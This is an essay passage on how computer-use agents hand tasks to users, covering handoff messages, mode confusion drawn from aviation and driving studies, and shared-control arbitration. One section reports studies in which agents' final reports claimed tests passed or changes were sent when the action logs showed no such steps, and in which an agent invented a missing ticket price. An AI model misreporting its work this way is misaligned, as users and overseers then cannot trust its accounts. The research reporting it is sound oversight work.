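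Jin and colleagues' desktop prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, with its status and one main control. A question from the agent stays there until the user reads or dismisses it. They report no user study, and their examples are background music, clocks, a software project's popularity and share prices, where a misunderstanding at a glance would do little harm.

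AgentLens is a system for phone agents that work in the background. When it needs the user, it can show the full app, part of it, or an interface generated for the occasion. The seat map alone would be enough for choosing a seat. For the payment, the traveller should see the whole page, because a partial view could hide a wrong date.

### Replaying the last few seconds

In *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy*, Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues (2006) tested a way to give people the state and a little history at once. Three robots assembled a square frame from beams and connectors, and called a remote operator when something went wrong. The system kept a recording of the last few seconds and replayed it to the operator, who had been busy with something else.

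The experiment's 32 participants played a video game between trials to simulate other work. In each trial, they watched a recording of a robot trying to attach a beam and chose which of seven errors had made it ask for help. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, a longer article by the same group, gives the full design. There were four displays: one robot's camera, that camera with a simplified drawing of the beam and connector, that camera with two other cameras, and all three cameras with the drawing. Each display came as a still picture or as a clip of 5, 10 or 20 seconds, which made 16 combinations. Each participant saw four of these combinations and did six trials with each.

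People answered fastest after 5 to 10 seconds of video from the one camera, with or without the drawing. The researchers timed them from the start of the clip and didn't let them answer until it ended. People who saw a still picture could answer at once, yet they took longer on average than people who had to watch a short clip first. The 20-second clips may look worse than they are, because nobody could answer in under 20 seconds.

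Accuracy improved with more cameras and longer clips. In the original paper, the most accurate combination was three cameras and 10 seconds of video, but the longer article favours 20 seconds, so the exact length deserves little weight. Sellner and colleagues point out that they timed only the diagnosis, and that a wrong one could waste more time on the repair than a quick answer saves. When an agent has paused with ten minutes left, a few extra seconds of viewing are worthwhile.

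A computer-use agent could replay its last few screenshots in the same way, which would show the traveller the seat map failing but not a wrong date the agent chose twenty steps earlier. The robot operators only had to explain a failure that had just happened in front of the cameras, so a recording of a few seconds suited their task unusually well.

### How doctors and pilots hand over

Hospital doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, and the incoming doctor can't review everything that happened in the last twelve hours. I-PASS is a structure for the handoff conversation and its written notes. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. Contingency plans cover what to do if something foreseeable goes wrong, such as a fever returning overnight. In the synthesis step, the incoming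 doctor repeats the main points back so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested I-PASS in nine paediatric residency programmes. They measured errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, then measured again at the same time of year.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
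|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% across 10,740 admissions. The conversations took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4. Harm that better communication couldn't have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from admitting healthier patients.

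Every hospital in the study introduced I-PASS, so there was no comparison group, and errors might have fallen anyway as other safety measures took effect. More than half of the reduction came from the two hospitals with the highest initial error rates, where some of the fall could be a return to normal after a bad period. Errors didn't fall significantly in three hospitals, and in one of those the rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether I-PASS had been introduced yet, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not.

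Even if the programme caused all of the improvement, the acronym was only one part of it. The doctors also had a two-hour workshop, role-playing practice, a computer course, and feedback from senior colleagues who watched them hand over. An agent can easily put its message under five headings, but its user won't be trained to read them.

Pilots use a much shorter exchange, because both can already see the instruments. In the procedure taught by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the pilot giving up control says "You have the flight controls". The other pilot takes them and answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the original sentence. The first pilot keeps flying until the answer comes, because the other might be looking at a map and not have taken over. The final repetition confirms to the second pilot that the first has heard the answer and let go.

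The pilots' acknowledgement settles who has control, while the doctors' repetition tests whether the receiver has understood. A pilot can truthfully say "I have the flight controls" without noticing that the aircraft is descending. When the traveller taps "Take over", the tap shows that they have accepted control, but not whether they have noticed the new fare. Before a payment, the software could ask the traveller to pick the arrival date and the price from a short list. That would be tiresome at every login but reasonable once per booking. The spoken exchange also lasts only a moment, so the screen still has to always show who is in control.

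### How well people check an agent's work

A person who receives a good account of the task still has to spot what is wrong with it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this, each with 12 people using the Magentic-UI prototype. The first used the pizza, tuna and aquarium errands described earlier. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium calculation were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and made up an estimate, and only three of those six users noticed.

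In the second experiment, people judged whether finished answers were right. They saw one of three summaries, each linked to screenshots: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with citations, or a specification. The specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one met, and then the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | People judged correctly when the answer was wrong | People judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
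|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each design came with its own three questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. But people's explanations also suggest that the design mattered, since those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A message that begins with a long list of sensible steps may, like the flowchart, reassure the traveller without helping them find the mistake. Participants especially liked the list of assumptions, which in a booking would include "one passenger, no checked bag".

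The third experiment tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change with 12 participants. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of a handoff message. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that its visual display helped people find key elements in an agent's record 38% faster, but finding a step is easier than recognising that it was wrong.

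Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between how people felt and what they knew. Their system, TaskVM, shows what the user wants to change, what must stay the same, and what the applications currently display. They had 37 people supervise recorded agent runs with TaskVM and with an ordinary chat window. On seven-point scales, participants rated their trust at 4.4 with chat and 5.5 with TaskVM, and how able they felt to recover from errors at 4.6 with chat and 5.6 with TaskVM.

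Participants were about 70% confident in their knowledge of the task with either interface. They answered every question in a set correctly 57% of the time with TaskVM and 45% of the time with chat. Only eight people answered questions under both conditions, and the difference was not significant among those eight.

When participants had to correct the task themselves, 18 of 35 attempts eventually succeeded with each interface. But no participant succeeded with both, and only one failed with both. That pattern would be very unlikely by chance, so something other than the interface, perhaps which tasks people got, probably determined which attempts succeeded. The equal success rates are therefore weak evidence that the two interfaces work equally well.

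### When the agent's own summary is wrong

All of these displays can mislead if they repeat the agent's mistakes. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first experiment, a participant read in the agent's log that the shopping cart held three items and believed it, although the cart held two.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares programming agents' final reports with the software's record of every action, using 5,851 sessions from real developers. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the record showed only searches through the test files. In another, the agent reported sending its changes to a shared server, but the record contained no command to do so.

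On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the recorded actions. The figure is low partly because a typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. A sentence like "I compared 40 fares" would count as leaving out 39 of them, although few travellers would want the full list. The omitted actions include routine steps that a summary should leave out, so the figure doesn't show how often the agents left out something important.

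When agents followed their plans, their reports matched what they had done. The more worrying finding is that the further they departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the original plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse, since it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading or editing, and the reports were written at the end of programming sessions, not at handoffs. But agents often hand over because the plan has failed, which may be when their reports are least reliable.

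Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also show why using another model to check the reports is not a complete solution. Their checking model judged that the record supported 67% of 99 claims, while a person judged that it supported 36%. The researchers deliberately sampled across the model's different verdicts, so neither figure estimates how often agents make false claims in general. But the model accepted far too many claims, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts on accuracy.

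In Yang and colleagues' system, TaskVM, a separate checker verifies the agent's work by comparing new screenshots with what the user wanted. In their automated test, TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent without it, but took 2.2 times as long. The checker and the agent ran on the same model, so both could misread a date in the same way. A checker that relies only on the screen also can't confirm effects that don't appear there.

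For those effects, the handoff software should consult the records of the service where they took place.

| The agent's claim | A record that can confirm it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I emailed the hotel" | The message in the sent folder | Whether the hotel has read it |
| "I updated the expense sheet" | The file's saved versions | Whether the new figures are right |
| "The flight is booked" | A booking reference in the airline account | Whether it is the flight the traveller wanted |
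| "I haven't paid anything" | The airline's bookings and the card's recent charges | Whether a charge is still on its way |

Records can replace only part of the agent's account. The airline's database doesn't record why the agent rejected the cheaper flight, and only the agent can report that it assumed there would be no checked bag. It makes sense to take facts about what the agent has changed from the records and reasons from the agent, labeled as its own.

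A full record is also too long for someone on a train to read, so the handoff message has to be selective. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests this kind of selection on programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. A monitor gets only the record from before the objection and must find the decision the user should have checked, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The reference answer gives the decision, its effect, and the choice the user needed to confirm. A handoff message could use the same form for anything the agent decided without instructions.

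### Two messages for the same booking

Here is a poor message for the stuck seat map, sent at 18:29:

> Great progress on your trip! I searched several sites, compared 40 flights, signed in, filled in the passenger form and reserved your seat. There's just a small issue with the seating page. Could you take a look when you get a chance?

And here is a better one:

> I need you to choose a seat by 18:42 Lisbon time. You haven't paid anything yet. You asked for a flight from Lisbon to Copenhagen that lands before noon tomorrow. The airline is holding the 07:10 flight, which lands at 11:45, for Ana Reis with no checked bag. It costs €265, up from €180 when I picked it. These details come from the airline's page at 18:29. I stopped because the seat map failed to load twice. You can choose a seat in the browser, reply "any seat" to have me skip the map, or reply "later" if you'd prefer the cheaper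 flight that lands at 14:00. I'll ask for your approval before paying. If you don't answer by 18:42, the hold will end and I won't buy anything.

The better message begins with the request and the deadline, because a locked phone may show only the first line. "When you get a chance" would lead the traveller to put the phone away and lose the fare. The deadline includes a time zone because Lisbon and Copenhagen are in different ones.

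"Reserved your seat" could mean that the airline is holding a fare, that the agent has chosen a place on the plane, or that the traveller has a ticket. The better message says that the airline is holding the flight and that the traveller hasn't paid. The poor message is mostly about the agent's work and never mentions that the price has risen by €85. The only history in the better message is the earlier price, which affects the decision.

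The message includes the passenger's name, the date and the missing bag so that the traveller can catch an error from an earlier page. It includes the time of the reading because the page may have changed since. Ideally, the software would copy these details from the page and the airline account into fixed fields in the message, so that the agent couldn't write €180 from memory.

"A small issue with the seating page" leaves the traveller to work out what went wrong and what to do about it. The better message gives the cause and a specific task, and "any seat" lets a traveller with no preference avoid taking over. Its last paragraph explains what will happen after they choose a seat or if they never see the message, like the contingency plan in a doctor's handoff.

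## Mode confusion: not knowing who is in control

Suppose the traveller opens the browser from the agent's message, chooses a seat and goes back to reading, expecting the agent to continue the booking. The agent does nothing because its software is waiting for the traveller to tap "Hand back". The page looks normal, but nobody is working on the booking, and the airline's hold ends at 18:42.

The traveller is wrong about the mode, the state of the system that determines what an input does and who acts next. Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the system is in. A mode error is an action or a failure to act that results from that belief and would have been right in the mode the person thought was active. An automation surprise happens when the system does something the person did not expect.

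Each of these can occur without the others. A traveller who wrongly believes the agent has stopped recording the screen is confused but makes no mode error until they type something private. A traveller who knows the agent is working may still be surprised when it emails the hotel.

In *The Humane Interface*, the interface designer Jef Raskin called an interface modal for a given gesture if the gesture's result depends on the system's current state and the user's attention is not on that state. With Caps Lock, for example, the same letter key can produce a small or a capital letter while the typist is thinking about the sentence. By this definition, a label in the corner of the screen does not remove a mode if the user is looking at the seat map.

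Mode confusion with a computer-use agent is more like mode confusion with an autopilot than with a word processor. An autopilot can change mode by itself, and a pilot who doesn't notice can cause an accident by doing nothing. In a word processor, only the user's actions change the mode, and a confused user does no harm until they type.

### What pilots miss

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots, one at a time, in a training simulator for the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on regular routes, and six were finishing their training on it. The hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco included routine tasks, such as changing the route, and problems that pilots could solve only if they knew what the automation was doing.

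Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with the routine tasks. The other problems were much harder. Just before takeoff, for example, the researchers asked how the pilots would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left this step out, and three of them realised their mistake when asked directly about the autothrottle. One of the four who answered correctly thought the step was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it was skipped.

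Later, the researchers switched off the signal that guides the aircraft's descent to the runway, which made its indicator disappear from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display.

Pilots also typed in a new target, such as an altitude, without switching on the mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't respond. This happened 11 times, nine of them to the six trainees. A traveller could make the same mistake by typing "take the later flight" into the chat while the agent is paused.

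Sarter and Woods designed the flight to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge, so the failure rates don't show how often pilots get into trouble on ordinary flights. The pilots also only described what they would do in the aborted takeoff, and in a real one some might have felt the throttles move and held them back. But the study shows that people can operate automation competently every day while misunderstanding what it will do in an unusual situation, which is when they are most likely to take over.

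Sarter later worked with Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens on a study that recorded where pilots looked. According to *What's it doing now* (Mumaw, 2000), ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 professionally made a one-hour simulated flight. The researchers artificially changed the display that names the current mode three times to see whether the pilots would notice.

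The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was on, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the new mode's name without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman therefore warn against treating a glance as proof of awareness in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*. They add that people can know things they haven't looked at.

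Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which professional pilots missed 30 to 40% of mode changes, even though the display drew a green box around each new mode to get their attention. Many of those misses were probably harmless, because a pilot who already expects a change loses little by not seeing the box.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the crew lost automatic speed control without noticing.

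The aircraft was too high as it approached the runway. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but it began a climb because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noted the change. The aircraft kept slowing down. By the time the crew tried to abort the landing, the aircraft was less than 100 feet up and could no longer climb away.

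According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilot believed the throttles were still automated. The pilot was an experienced Airbus captain who was learning to fly the 777, so habits from Airbus automation may have contributed to the mistake.

The pilot meant to stop the climb, but the same action also changed the mode and ended automatic speed control. The airline argued that the autothrottle should have kept the aircraft at a safe speed even in HOLD, and KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB attributed the accident only partly to mode confusion. It also blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, not watching their speed and aborting the landing too late. It listed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as a contributing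 factor that made mode error more likely.

### Drivers who think the car is steering

Pilots train for years, so drivers may be a better guide to how ordinary users behave. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed videos of the 12 Tesla drivers from the motorway study of takeover times described earlier in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?* The drivers had received only a short introduction to Autopilot, much as a new owner would. During drives of about 40 minutes, four of the 12 were confused about the mode, one of them twice, and each time the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off.

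Some drivers had failed to switch Autopilot on properly, some had misread the display, and others had switched it off by nudging the steering wheel. One driver wanted to see whether the car would leave the motorway by itself and kept both hands hovering beside the wheel. A slight touch had already switched Autopilot off, so nobody was steering. When the car didn't take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it."

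The researchers could count only confusion that showed in what drivers said or did, so they may have missed some. The experiment also asked drivers to switch modes more often than they normally would, which gave them more chances to get confused about the mode. Four out of 12 is therefore a poor estimate of how common the problem is on ordinary journeys.

People can also make the opposite mistake and believe that they have control when the machine still has some of it. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions*, surveyed 838 people about a car that was controlling its own speed and steering. About 46% said that if the driver turned the steering wheel to override the car, the driver would then control the speed. In all nine car brands whose manuals the researchers checked, the car would continue to control it. A driver who believes otherwise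 may be alarmed when the car accelerates.

An online survey measures what drivers expect, but on the road they would feel the car speed up. The brands also differ in what happens when the driver turns the wheel. This switches off the steering assistance in five of the nine and leaves it on in the other four, so experience with one car can mislead a driver in the next. Someone who uses two agents could have the same problem if moving the mouse stops only one of them.

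Adding modes can cause more confusion. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) put 16 people in a car with a manual mode, a supervised mode and an unsupervised mode. A hidden driver in the back seat simulated the automation. Five participants took their hands off the wheel in the supervised mode, where they were supposed to keep them on. Three kept their hands on the wheel in the unsupervised mode, where they didn't need to. Some of these people may have been testing the car or acting out of habit.

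The confusion was clearer when the unsupervised mode ended. After the first request to take over, three participants didn't know which mode they were in. Two of them had expected the car to return to the supervised mode they had used before, but it had switched to manual driving. Similarly, a traveller might expect an agent to resume what it was doing before a takeover, when in fact it has paused.

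### A formal test for ambiguous modes

Experiments can find mode confusion only after someone has built the system. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to look for it in the design by comparing two diagrams. The first is a complete model of the machine, with every mode and every event that changes the mode. The second is the user's model, which is usually simpler and contains only what the user can learn from the display and the instructions.

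The designer also lists the differences that matter to the user's task, such as whether the next "OK" will spend money. The test then starts both models in matching states, applies every possible event to both, and records each combination of machine mode and user state that can result. If the same user state can occur with two machine modes that differ in one of the listed ways, the user can't tell what will happen next, and the design fails.

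A user's mental model of the agent can safely leave out a lot. A traveller doesn't need to know whether the agent is taking a screenshot or choosing its next click, because the traveller would do the same thing in either case.

### An agent with five modes

A hypothetical agent has five modes: acting, paused, awaiting approval, user in control, and user in control with recording off. It works in a remote browser, and the traveller must choose "Take over" before their taps reach the page. The table lists the events that change the agent's mode.

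| Current mode | Event | Next mode | Who or what causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Traveller taps "Pause" | Paused | Traveller |
| Acting | Agent reaches a payment | Awaiting approval | Software |
| Awaiting approval | Traveller types "OK" | Acting, starting with the payment | Traveller |
| Awaiting approval | Traveller types "no" | Paused | Traveller |
| Awaiting approval | Two minutes pass | Paused | Software |
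| Paused | Traveller taps "Continue" | Acting | Traveller |
| Acting, paused or awaiting approval | Traveller taps "Take over" | User in control | Traveller |
| User in control | A password field appears | User in control, recording off | Software |
| User in control, recording off | The password page closes | User in control | Software |
| User in control, recording on or off | Traveller taps "Hand back" | Acting | Traveller |

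Suppose the traveller thinks the agent has only two states, "working" and "waiting for me". The traveller would treat four of the five modes as "waiting for me", so there are six pairs of modes they can't tell apart. The same input has different results in the two modes of each pair.

| Modes the traveller confuses | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paused and awaiting approval (one pair) | Typing "OK" in the chat | Nothing in the first, a €265 payment in the second |
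| Either of those and either user-in-control mode (four pairs) | Tapping the page | Nothing in the first, a real click in the second |
| User in control with recording on and with it off (one pair) | Typing a card number | The agent's screenshots include it in the first but not in the second |

All six pairs fail the test, but some failures are more serious than others. A traveller who taps a page that doesn't respond soon realises they haven't taken over. A traveller who types "OK" to acknowledge a message, just after the agent has asked for approval, buys a ticket by accident. If the traveller means to approve the purchase but types "OK" a few seconds after the two minutes run out, nothing happens, and they may go to the airport believing they have a ticket.

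Running the two models together also shows how a change of mode can expose a secret. The traveller takes over, and a password field appears with a notice that recording is off. They log in, and the payment page replaces the password page. The software turns recording back on, but the traveller's model doesn't change, so they type their card number believing the agent can't see it.

A design that fails this test needs fixing, but one that passes could still confuse people. The test depends on the designer's guess about what users believe, and it assumes that users will notice and understand any signal they get. On flight 214, three pilots missed the autothrottle's change to a mode that had its own name. The test also shows only that confusion is possible, not how likely it is.

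### Whether the findings apply to agents

The case for expecting mode confusion among users of computer-use agents rests on four claims:

1. Agents have modes in which the same input has different results.
2. The mode can change without a command from the user.
3. Users often get no clear signal of the change where they are looking.
4. Under these conditions, people lose track of the mode, as some pilots and drivers do.

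Agents have such modes. Operator had at least two, watch mode and takeover mode. Feng and colleagues confused them when describing the product, not when using it, but the mistake suggests that the names were not much help. Agents have far fewer modes than an airliner, whose automation can be in separate modes for power, climb and direction at the same time.

Agents can also change mode without a command. Operator could pause when the user left the page, a Copilot Studio agent stops when a reviewer misses the deadline, and Claude Code returns decisions to the user after its actions are repeatedly blocked. The companies' documents describe these changes but don't show how often users miss them.

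The quality of the signal varies more. On a shared desktop, a moving cursor shows that the agent is acting, but an agent choosing its next step can look like one that has stopped. When the agent works in a background window or a remote browser, the user doesn't see the cursor. A pilot sits in front of the mode display, while the traveller's phone may be in a pocket. However, an agent can send a message such as "I've stopped and need you to choose a seat", which is much easier to understand than the word HOLD.

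It is less certain that desktop users will lose track of an agent's mode as pilots and drivers do. Pilots have to follow a more complicated system while flying an aircraft, and a desktop user who is unsure can usually stop and read the page. But desktop users have no training, which may make them do worse. Experience did help the pilots in Sarter and Woods' study, where only two of the 14 experienced pilots forgot to switch on a mode, compared with five of the six trainees.

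A short explanation may be enough for simpler systems. VDA, the German car industry's association, reports that hands-free driving did not increase mode confusion when drivers were told beforehand what their role was and how the system worked. The association's members sell such systems, so independent confirmation would be useful. If the finding holds, an agent could reduce confusion by explaining the user's role and how it works in two sentences at the first takeover.

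No published experiment seems to measure how often users of computer-use agents are wrong about who is in control. In related studies of agent interfaces, Yang and colleagues tested what people knew about the state of a task, and Guo and colleagues recorded when people stepped in. But someone who knows the state of a task, such as which flight the agent has chosen, may still not know whether the agent is about to pay for it.

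Researchers could test for mode confusion by freezing the screen at random moments and asking participants who has control. Sarter and Woods object to this method because the question prompts people to think about control when they might otherwise have ignored it. They prefer to include events that people will respond to differently depending on whether they know the mode. In a test with a ticket-buying agent, the researchers could let an approval request expire without a message, then see whether participants check that they have a ticket.

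Even without that experiment, the driving studies and the agents' own documentation suggest that some mode confusion is likely. It will usually do less harm than in a car or an aircraft. If the traveller and the agent are each waiting for the other to act, the traveller loses time and perhaps the fare. Mode confusion is more serious when a mistaken belief about who is in control leads to a payment, a sent message or an exposed password, so designers should deal with those cases first.

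### Designing modes that people can follow

The most reliable remedy is to have fewer modes. Sarter and Woods recommend this for aircraft, while acknowledging that customers' demands and the need for efficiency push designers to add more. The five-mode agent could work with three modes. It could keep recording off whenever the user is in control, as Operator did, although the agent would then have less information about what the user had done. It could also treat a pause as a takeover, so that the traveller can use the page as soon as the agent stops.

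The remaining modes would be acting, awaiting approval, and user in control. The traveller's "waiting for me" would then cover two modes instead of four, leaving one ambiguous pair instead of six. A "Pay €265" button that appears only when the agent needs approval would prevent a stray "OK" from buying anything. But because pause and takeover would be combined, a traveller who only wanted to look at the page could change something with an accidental tap.

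Some modes, which Raskin called quasimodes, last only while the user keeps doing something. Holding down Shift produces capital letters just as Caps Lock does, but few people forget that they are holding a key. On a desktop, an agent could pause when the user holds down a key to make a quick correction, and stay paused after the user lets go. This wouldn't suit a long login on a phone.

Software should always tell the user when the mode changes, even when the user's own action caused the change. The message should give the consequence as well as the name of the mode, for example "Recording is on again. I can see what you type." Sarter and Woods consider a stricter rule, under which every person and machine involved must agree to an input before it takes effect, but point out that so much checking would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. For an agent, it makes sense to require the user's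 agreement only for changes that give the agent more control, and stopping the agent should never need anyone's consent.

The person also has to notice the signal, and people often miss a purely visual one. In the Tesla study, the car displayed a warning after a driver's hands had been off the wheel for a minute, and added a tone 15 seconds later if they were still off. Seven of the 20 visual warnings were followed by the tone. One driver missed the visual warning, looked confused when the tone sounded, and took the wheel only after the safety driver explained what to do.

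Sound is not a complete solution either. In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020), Wilson and colleagues observed 21 drivers on a public highway. Kim and colleagues report that drivers in that study missed an accidental deactivation even though a sound accompanied the visual signal. People who hear a sound may know that something has changed without knowing what. If an agent makes the same noise for every minor event, users will probably learn to ignore it, as Claude Code's testers seem to have done with permission requests.

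An agent could therefore reserve sound or vibration for changes that require the user to act, and put the explanation where the user is already looking, such as in a label beside the cursor on a desktop. It should also avoid signalling a change by removing an indicator, such as by turning off a red recording light, since the pilots were slow to notice when an indicator disappeared.

In the traveller's case, the best place for a message is on the seat map, where it could appear as soon as they choose a seat: "You're still in control. Tap 'Hand back' and I'll continue to the payment page." If they put the phone away without tapping, the phone could vibrate once and show the same message on the lock screen, with the time the hold ends.

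## Arbitration when the person and the agent both act

Suppose the traveller has started choosing a seat, but the agent's software hasn't registered the takeover and the agent is still trying to reload the seat map. Both are sending clicks to the same page. The arbitration policy determines which clicks take effect. Any system that two parties can operate has such a policy, even if nobody designed it. On an ordinary desktop, every click takes effect in the order it arrives.

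Most research on arbitration comes from robotics, where a person steers a wheelchair or a robot arm and the machine tries to help.

### Blending two inputs

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe many earlier methods with one formula. A person moves a robot arm by remote control, the robot predicts what the person is trying to do, and the arm makes a mixture of the two movements:

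u = (1 − a) × h + a × r

Here h is the person's input, r is the movement the robot would choose, and u is the movement the arm makes. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of control. It can change from moment to moment, for example as the robot's estimate of what the person wants becomes more certain.

If someone with an unsteady hand aims 10 cm to the left of a bottle, and the robot aims straight at it with a weight of 0.5, the arm ends up only 5 cm off. Blending lets a person succeed with less precise movements, provided the robot is aiming at the right bottle.

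Traded control is the special case in which a is always either 0 or 1. When a is 0, the person's input takes effect unchanged, and when it is 1, the robot's does. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) likewise treats switching as blending with a step function, a weight that jumps from one value to the other. Weighted averages remain a common starting point for new methods, according to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025).

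### Two safe inputs and one collision

Averaging two good plans can produce a bad one. Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar one metre wide. The person steers to pass one metre to the left of the pillar's centre, and the robot steers to pass one metre to the right. With equal weights, the robot drives straight into the pillar. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 takes the robot within half a metre of the centre, so it would hit the pillar even if it had no width. Traded control avoids this collision because the robot follows one plan or the other.

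*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) uses this kind of case to argue against weighted averages. A weighted average takes only one plan from each party, although the person might be equally happy to pass on the right. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) proves that averaging is in general not the best way to balance safety, efficiency and agreement between person and machine.

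An obvious repair is a guard that ignores any human command the robot classifies as unsafe, but it can block a good command when the operator knows something the robot's sensors can't detect. In a thought experiment by Trautman, a robot is waiting behind a crowd at some lifts. Its operator hears a lift arriving and steers straight ahead, knowing that the crowd is about to clear. The robot's sensors detect only people in the way, so the guard overrides the operator and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the crowd. A thought experiment can't show how often guards fail this way. Instead of a guard, Trautman proposes considering several possible futures for the person, the robot and the surroundings, and following the most probable combination.

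### Planning for several goals

Shervin Javdani and colleagues' method lets a robot help a person without settling on one guess about the person's goal. As Oh and colleagues describe it, the method chooses the assistance with the lowest expected cost while the goal is still unknown.

Suppose a person using a robot arm might want either a bottle or a box. If the arm moves straight ahead, it will be six seconds from either object. If it turns towards the bottle now, it will be four seconds from the bottle and ten from the box. When both goals are equally likely, turning leaves an average of seven seconds to go, so moving straight ahead is better. Once the bottle is more than two-thirds likely, the arm should turn. The robot can therefore help before the goal is certain, whereas a system that waits until it is confident would leave the person to do all the early work. The method still depends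 on the right goal being among those the robot considers.

Oh and colleagues cite Javdani's work as part of the evidence that some users would rather keep control than accept help, even if the task takes longer.

In another approach, the robot adjusts its own path to whatever the person does, and nobody has to set a weight. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (Maeda, 2022) gives the robot a path that behaves somewhat like a spring. The person can push the robot aside, and it heads for the goal from its new position. Maeda also shows why a fixed weight is hard to choose. A simulated operator could avoid an obstacle in one scene only if the robot's share of control was at most 0.1, but the limit was 0.6 when the obstacle was somewhere else.

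Eleven people tried Maeda's method on a simulated mobile robot. They performed about as well as with ordinary remote control and often intervened over 60% less. Part of that reduction came from the assisted robot driving forward by itself, so participants only had to steer.

One version of the method continuously mixes the person's and the robot's inputs. In the other, the robot pauses its plan whenever the person acts and continues from the new position when they let go. The second version is the better model for computer-use agents because they can pause more easily than a moving vehicle.

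### When the robot guesses wrong

Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much control a robot should take when it may have misidentified the person's goal. Eight students guided a robot arm towards the farther of two objects on a table. In half of the trials, the researchers gave the robot the right target. In the rest, the robot predicted the nearer object until the student's movements made the real target clear.

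The robot had a timid mode, in which its share of control rose with its confidence but never became total, and an aggressive mode, in which it took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold. Its confidence depended only on how close the person's arm was to the predicted object, so it could be very high even when the prediction was wrong.

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong guess by the robot added 30.1 seconds. Timid help was faster when the robot guessed wrong, while aggressive help was faster for every participant when it guessed right and the object was hard to reach. The two modes took about the same time on easy tasks when the robot guessed right.

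Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but the robot was wrong in half of the trials by design. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. If the gains and losses add up, a wrong guess in aggressive mode must lose roughly 48 seconds and a right guess must save roughly 9. These figures are rough because the study had eight participants, but they suggest that an assistant that takes over needs to be right much more than half of the time.

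People mostly preferred the faster mode. On easy tasks, though, some chose timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others moved along with the aggressive robot without realising that they had lost control, a case of mode confusion that was harmless because the robot was doing what they wanted. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a shorter account of the study, adds that after seeing the robot make a mistake, users distrusted the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from the robot's movement whether it was right. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

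### When both keep taking control

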